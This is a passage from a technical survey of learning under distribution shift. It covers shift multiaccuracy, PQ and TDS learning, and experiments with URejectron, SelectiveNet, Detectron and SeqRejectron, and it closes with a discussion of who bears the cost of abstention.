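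Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the opt_train term by asking for a different kind of hypothesis. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of h is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\sup_{f\in C}\left(\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_{\text{train}}[y\neq f(x)]\right).$$

If this is at most ε, a rule with a training error of 3% disagrees with h on at most 3% + ε of the test inputs. The definition involves training labels and test inputs, but no test labels.

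When h mislabels a test point, either f\* mislabels it too or h and f\* disagree on it. The first happens with probability λ_test and the second with probability at most λ_train + SMAE(h), so the test error is at most λ + SMAE(h).

Suppose all inputs are identical, 60% of training labels are 1, and C contains only "always 0" and "always 1". ERM chooses "always 1", which has a training error of 40%. If all test labels are 0, then λ = 60% and the test error of "always 1" is 100%, which equals λ + opt_train. A hypothesis that answers 1 with probability 60% has a test error of only 60%, which equals λ. Its shift multiaccuracy error is zero, although its training error is 48%, higher than the 40% for "always 1". Stavropoulos notes that randomised hypotheses like this one may be unavoidable in general.

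In the new definition of agnostic TDS learning, an accepted h must have a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε. This is equivalent to requiring a test error of at most λ + ε for every possible labelling of the test inputs at once. A learner can meet this requirement by first using an agnostic learner as a subroutine to find an h that satisfies the same condition under P, and then testing whether the discrepancy between h and the rules in C changes under Q. The existing test based on Chow parameters checks for this change, so the known upper bounds on running time still hold, including d^Õ(1/ε²) for halfspaces under a Gaussian P.

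Hardness results for agnostic learning also carry over if flipping all of a rule's labels always gives another rule in the class. When P = Q, the learner must produce a *multiaccurate* hypothesis. A reduction by Casacuberta and colleagues turns any algorithm that does this into an agnostic learner, but ε grows to order √ε. For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, this gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) on the running time of *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. The square root in the reduction accounts for the gap between this bound and the upper bound.

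Stavropoulos also shows that the number of samples needed depends, up to polynomial factors, on the *Rademacher complexity* of C under P, which measures how well rules in C can match random labels. The lower bound holds even when one rule fits all the training labels, because the new definition still lets the test labels follow a different rule.

These results concern learners that reject whole test sets, and domain adaptation without rejection. Neither uses a selector, so the results don't apply directly to PQ learning. A multiaccurate h might also help remove opt_train from the PQ bound, because h would disagree with f\* on at most λ_train + ε of P. The λ_train/η term would remain, as in the example with ten findings, where opt_train is already zero.

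## What happened when these ideas were tried on data?

Many of the earlier bounds only become useful with millions of examples, so they are a poor guide to how the methods behave on ordinary data sets. Three sets of experiments tested the ideas on letters, medical data and a simulated lander, each using a simpler procedure than the one the corresponding theorems cover.

### Repeated mistakes and capital letters

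Goldwasser and colleagues trained two classifiers, a random forest and a small neural network, on lower-case letters from EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. On fresh lower-case letters, the forest had an error rate of 3.6% and the network 1.3%. The paper then used two kinds of test set:

- **Repeated errors.** To imitate a spammer, they looked for letters that the trained classifier got wrong and filled the test set with thousands of almost identical copies.
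- **Capitals.** They mixed lower-case letters with upper-case ones, which the classifiers had never seen. A capital A still counted as an "a".

A one-round version of URejectron chose which letters to reject. It trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects every input that looks too much like test data. A stricter cut-off rejects more letters and leaves fewer errors. On both test sets, a suitable cut-off gave few rejections under P and few errors under Q. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't state exact rates.

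It does give exact rates for SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone:

| Test letters | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Lower-case and capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The two numbers in the last row add up to more than 100%, so the error rate must be a share of the letters SelectiveNet answered, unlike the selective error in PQ learning. SelectiveNet rejected only slightly more letters than usual on the repeated errors, so watching its rejection rate would hardly have revealed a problem. It did well on the capitals without seeing any test inputs, so only the repeated errors show why a selector needs them.

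The one-round method has no PQ guarantee. It drops URejectron's pairs of rules and the heavy weight on training points, so nothing prevents it from rejecting training data. With halfspaces, it can also miss a dense test cluster between the training points. A random forest can isolate one, which may be why the method was good enough here.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues called this method a baseline and asked for a comparison with the full algorithm. The reviewer also thought the repeated errors were too easy to spot, and suggested blending pairs of misclassified letters to make a more varied attack. The authors replied but still hadn't tested the full algorithm, even on toy data, so the reviewer kept the same score.

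### An alarm for harmful shift

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) stayed closer to Rejectron's search for rules that fit the training data but disagree with h on the test data. Its method, Detectron, takes a classifier f already in use and a small unlabelled test sample. Detectron raises an alarm if other classifiers can do about as well as f on data from P while disagreeing with it on much of the sample, because f's answers there are then doubtful.

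It trains each alternative classifier g from a copy of f. On training points, g should give the correct label. On test points, it should give any label except f's. If there are N possible labels and g gives label c the probability ŷ_c, the loss on a test point x is

$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log \hat y_c .$$

This loss is smallest when g rules out f's label and spreads its probability evenly over the others.

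Detectron gives each test point a small weight, 1/(m + 1) for m test points, whereas Rejectron copies the training points. With 50 test points, contradicting f on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than one correct training label. But training minimises a smooth loss rather than these counts, so g can still get worse on ordinary data. Detectron therefore stops training g if its accuracy on held-out data from P falls more than five percentage points below f's.

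The full test works as follows:

1. Train up to five alternative classifiers in turn, each on the test points where none of the earlier ones contradicted f.
2. Compute the share of the test sample on which at least one of them contradicts f.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on 100 samples of the same size from P. This can be done before any test data arrives.
4. Raise the alarm if the share for the test sample is higher than in 95% of the runs on P.

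The comparison in step 4 is necessary because flexible models can learn to contradict f on ordinary points too. In an experiment with 100 images, the difference between shifted and unshifted data peaked after about 50 training batches. After much longer training, the classifiers contradicted f on nearly everything in both cases, so the difference disappeared.

A second version of the test averages the probabilities that f and the alternatives give each label, then computes the *entropy* of the average, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. It then compares the entropies in the test sample with those in a sample from P.

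### How often the alarm went off

Ginsberg and colleagues used three data sets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer version of the CIFAR-10 image collection, assembled in a subtly different way. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, in which the task is to find metastases. The UCI heart disease data has 920 patient records from several countries. f performed much worse on the shifted data in all three cases.

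The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random test samples, with the false alarm rate set to 5%. The last column gives the best of the seven competing methods in each row.

| Data | Test points | Disagreement | Entropy | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
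| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

The clearest result is on tissue images, where Detectron detected the shift in 97% of ten-image samples and the best competitor in 42%. Detectron's small leads on CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images are within the standard error of about five percentage points. On the heart data, Detectron used boosted decision trees while most competitors used a small neural network, so the choice of model may explain part of the difference.

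One competing method trains a classifier to separate training inputs from test inputs, as in the EMNIST experiment. It detected the shift in 11% of the samples of ten tissue images. It has to hold back some of the ten images to check whether the classifier really separates the two groups, while Detectron uses all ten and starts from a model already trained for the task. With samples of 50 heart patients, the classifier method detected the shift 98% of the time, well ahead of Detectron's disagreement version.

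All three shifts made f perform worse, so the experiments don't show how often Detectron would raise no alarm when a shift is harmless. But the disagreements did tend to indicate real errors, since on both CIFAR sets f was more accurate on the images where all the classifiers agreed. Its accuracy where they all agreed also rose as Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers.

### What the alarm doesn't guarantee

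Detectron's calibration on samples from P limits false alarms to about 5% when P = Q. In TDS terms, this is a form of completeness, but Detectron has no soundness guarantee, so when it raises no alarm, the user has no bound on f's error. With ten images from CIFAR-10.1, it raised no alarm about two thirds of the time, even though f was less accurate on CIFAR-10.1 than on P.

The PQ guarantee depends largely on the true rule being one of the alternatives Rejectron considers. A neural network trained for a few batches may not find an alternative even if one exists. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test can fail when the model class is so flexible that the training data constrains it too little.

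Their one theorem covers a different version of the test, which trains g on half of the test sample and counts disagreements on the other half. Suppose we compare n fresh points from Q with n fresh points from P. If P = Q, both counts have the same distribution, so the probability that the count for Q is higher is half the probability that the counts differ. Ties are rarest when g contradicts f on half of all inputs, so this probability is at most

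$$\frac12\left(1-\binom{2n}{n}4^{-n}\right).$$

For n = 10 this is about 41%. If the true probability is higher, P and Q must differ, but the difference may be harmless. Detectron counts disagreements on the same points it trained on, because splitting a sample of ten would leave too few. The method that turns a PQ learner into a TDS learner instead counts rejections on fresh points.

### Policies that know when to stop

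*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions, such as those a self-driving car makes, where each decision affects the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The learner gets an expert's states and actions from a training environment, but only the states from a test environment where actions have different effects. For example, a company might have full records from its own cars in one city. For another city, it might have only public dashcam footage, which doesn't show how the drivers steered.

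The learner outputs a policy and a rule for when to stop. Two quantities replace the rejection rate and the selective error:

- The *stopping rate* is the probability that the policy stops before the end of an episode in the training environment.
- The *stopped regret* is how much more the policy costs than the expert in the test environment, counting only the steps before the stop.

Running Rejectron separately at each step makes the bound on the number of demonstrations grow with the square of the number of steps, which is a factor of a million for episodes of 1,000 steps. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this by checking whole episodes. It picks a base policy and a small set of other policies, called *validators*, that all match every training demonstration. In use, it follows the base policy and stops at the first state where any validator would act differently.

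The expert might also be one of the policies that fit the demonstrations, so the validators should disagree with the base policy no later than the expert would. If we draw the expert and K validators at random from the same distribution over policies, then by symmetry the expert disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, this is 5%. The real expert is fixed and unknown, but the minimax theorem from game theory shows that some way of drawing K validators does almost as well against every possible expert.

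The main theorem is for policies that don't act randomly, with the expert in a finite class Π. Let m be the number of training demonstrations, n the number of test demonstrations, C the largest possible cost of an episode, and η a tolerance that the user chooses. Leaving out a small allowance for inexact computation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{stopping rate}\le\frac{2Z}{m},\qquad \text{stopped regret}\le C\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

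$$Z=\left(\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil\,\lceil 2/\eta\rceil+1\right)\ln|\Pi|+\ln(5/\delta).$$

With 2¹⁰⁰ policies, η = δ = 0.05 and a million demonstrations of each kind, the policy stops in at most 3.9% of training episodes, and its stopped regret is at most 15% of C. With the best choice of η and m = n, both bounds shrink like √(ln|Π|/n), the same square-root rate as for Rejectron. Episode length affects the bounds only if it raises C or the size of Π.

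Policies that act randomly need more data. Two of them may differ only slightly at each step, so the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a threshold. The known method needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ training demonstrations to keep both quantities below ε (with C = 1), while the proven minimum is on the order of 1/ε³. If no policy in Π matches the expert exactly, the limits also grow with the square root of the mismatch, much like the √λ in PQ learning.

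The stopped regret excludes everything after the stop, so a car could have a low regret and still hand over control when nobody can rescue the situation. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also bound the extra cost of the whole episode when the expert takes over at the stop.

The method was tested on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a craft has to land on a pad. Training had no wind, while the test environment had a steady wind and a stronger initial push. In each of 20 trials, the learner had 30 demonstrations of each kind and used three validators. As the threshold rose, handovers quickly fell to almost zero in the training environment but fell much more slowly in the test environment. At a threshold of 2, the policy rarely handed over control in training but reliably detected the wind.

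The theorem gives no guarantee at this threshold, because its limit on the difference between the learner's and the expert's behaviour is at least three times the threshold, or 6, and the difference can never exceed 1. The experiment also chose validators with a heuristic instead of the proven method. The heuristic samples plausible policies and keeps those that differ most from the learner on the test data.

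### Who gets refused

A selector rejects inputs unlike the training data, so its rejections are likely to affect people whom that data underrepresents. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that abstaining can protect these groups from harmful errors but can also deny them correct answers. A rejection can also expose people who would rather stay anonymous by marking them as unusual.

A whole-set alarm can deny everyone at a site the benefits of a system. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a model from hospital A that Detectron marks as safe for hospitals B and C but not for D, so patients at D may get worse care. When they trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, Detectron quickly raised the alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. The alarm may well be justified, but those people still don't have a model that works for them.

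Both papers warn that developers could use abstention as a substitute for collecting representative data. The NeurIPS reviewer who criticised the EMNIST experiment doubted that a developer would end up in this position innocently. To run a PQ learner on faces missing from the training data, a developer has to know that they are missing, collect photographs of them, and then decide not to label them. The reviewer considered it unethical to skip the labelling just to save money.

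An operator who records each person's group can check without labels how evenly refusals are spread across groups. Checking whether the refused people would have received correct answers requires labels, which could also help train a better classifier.
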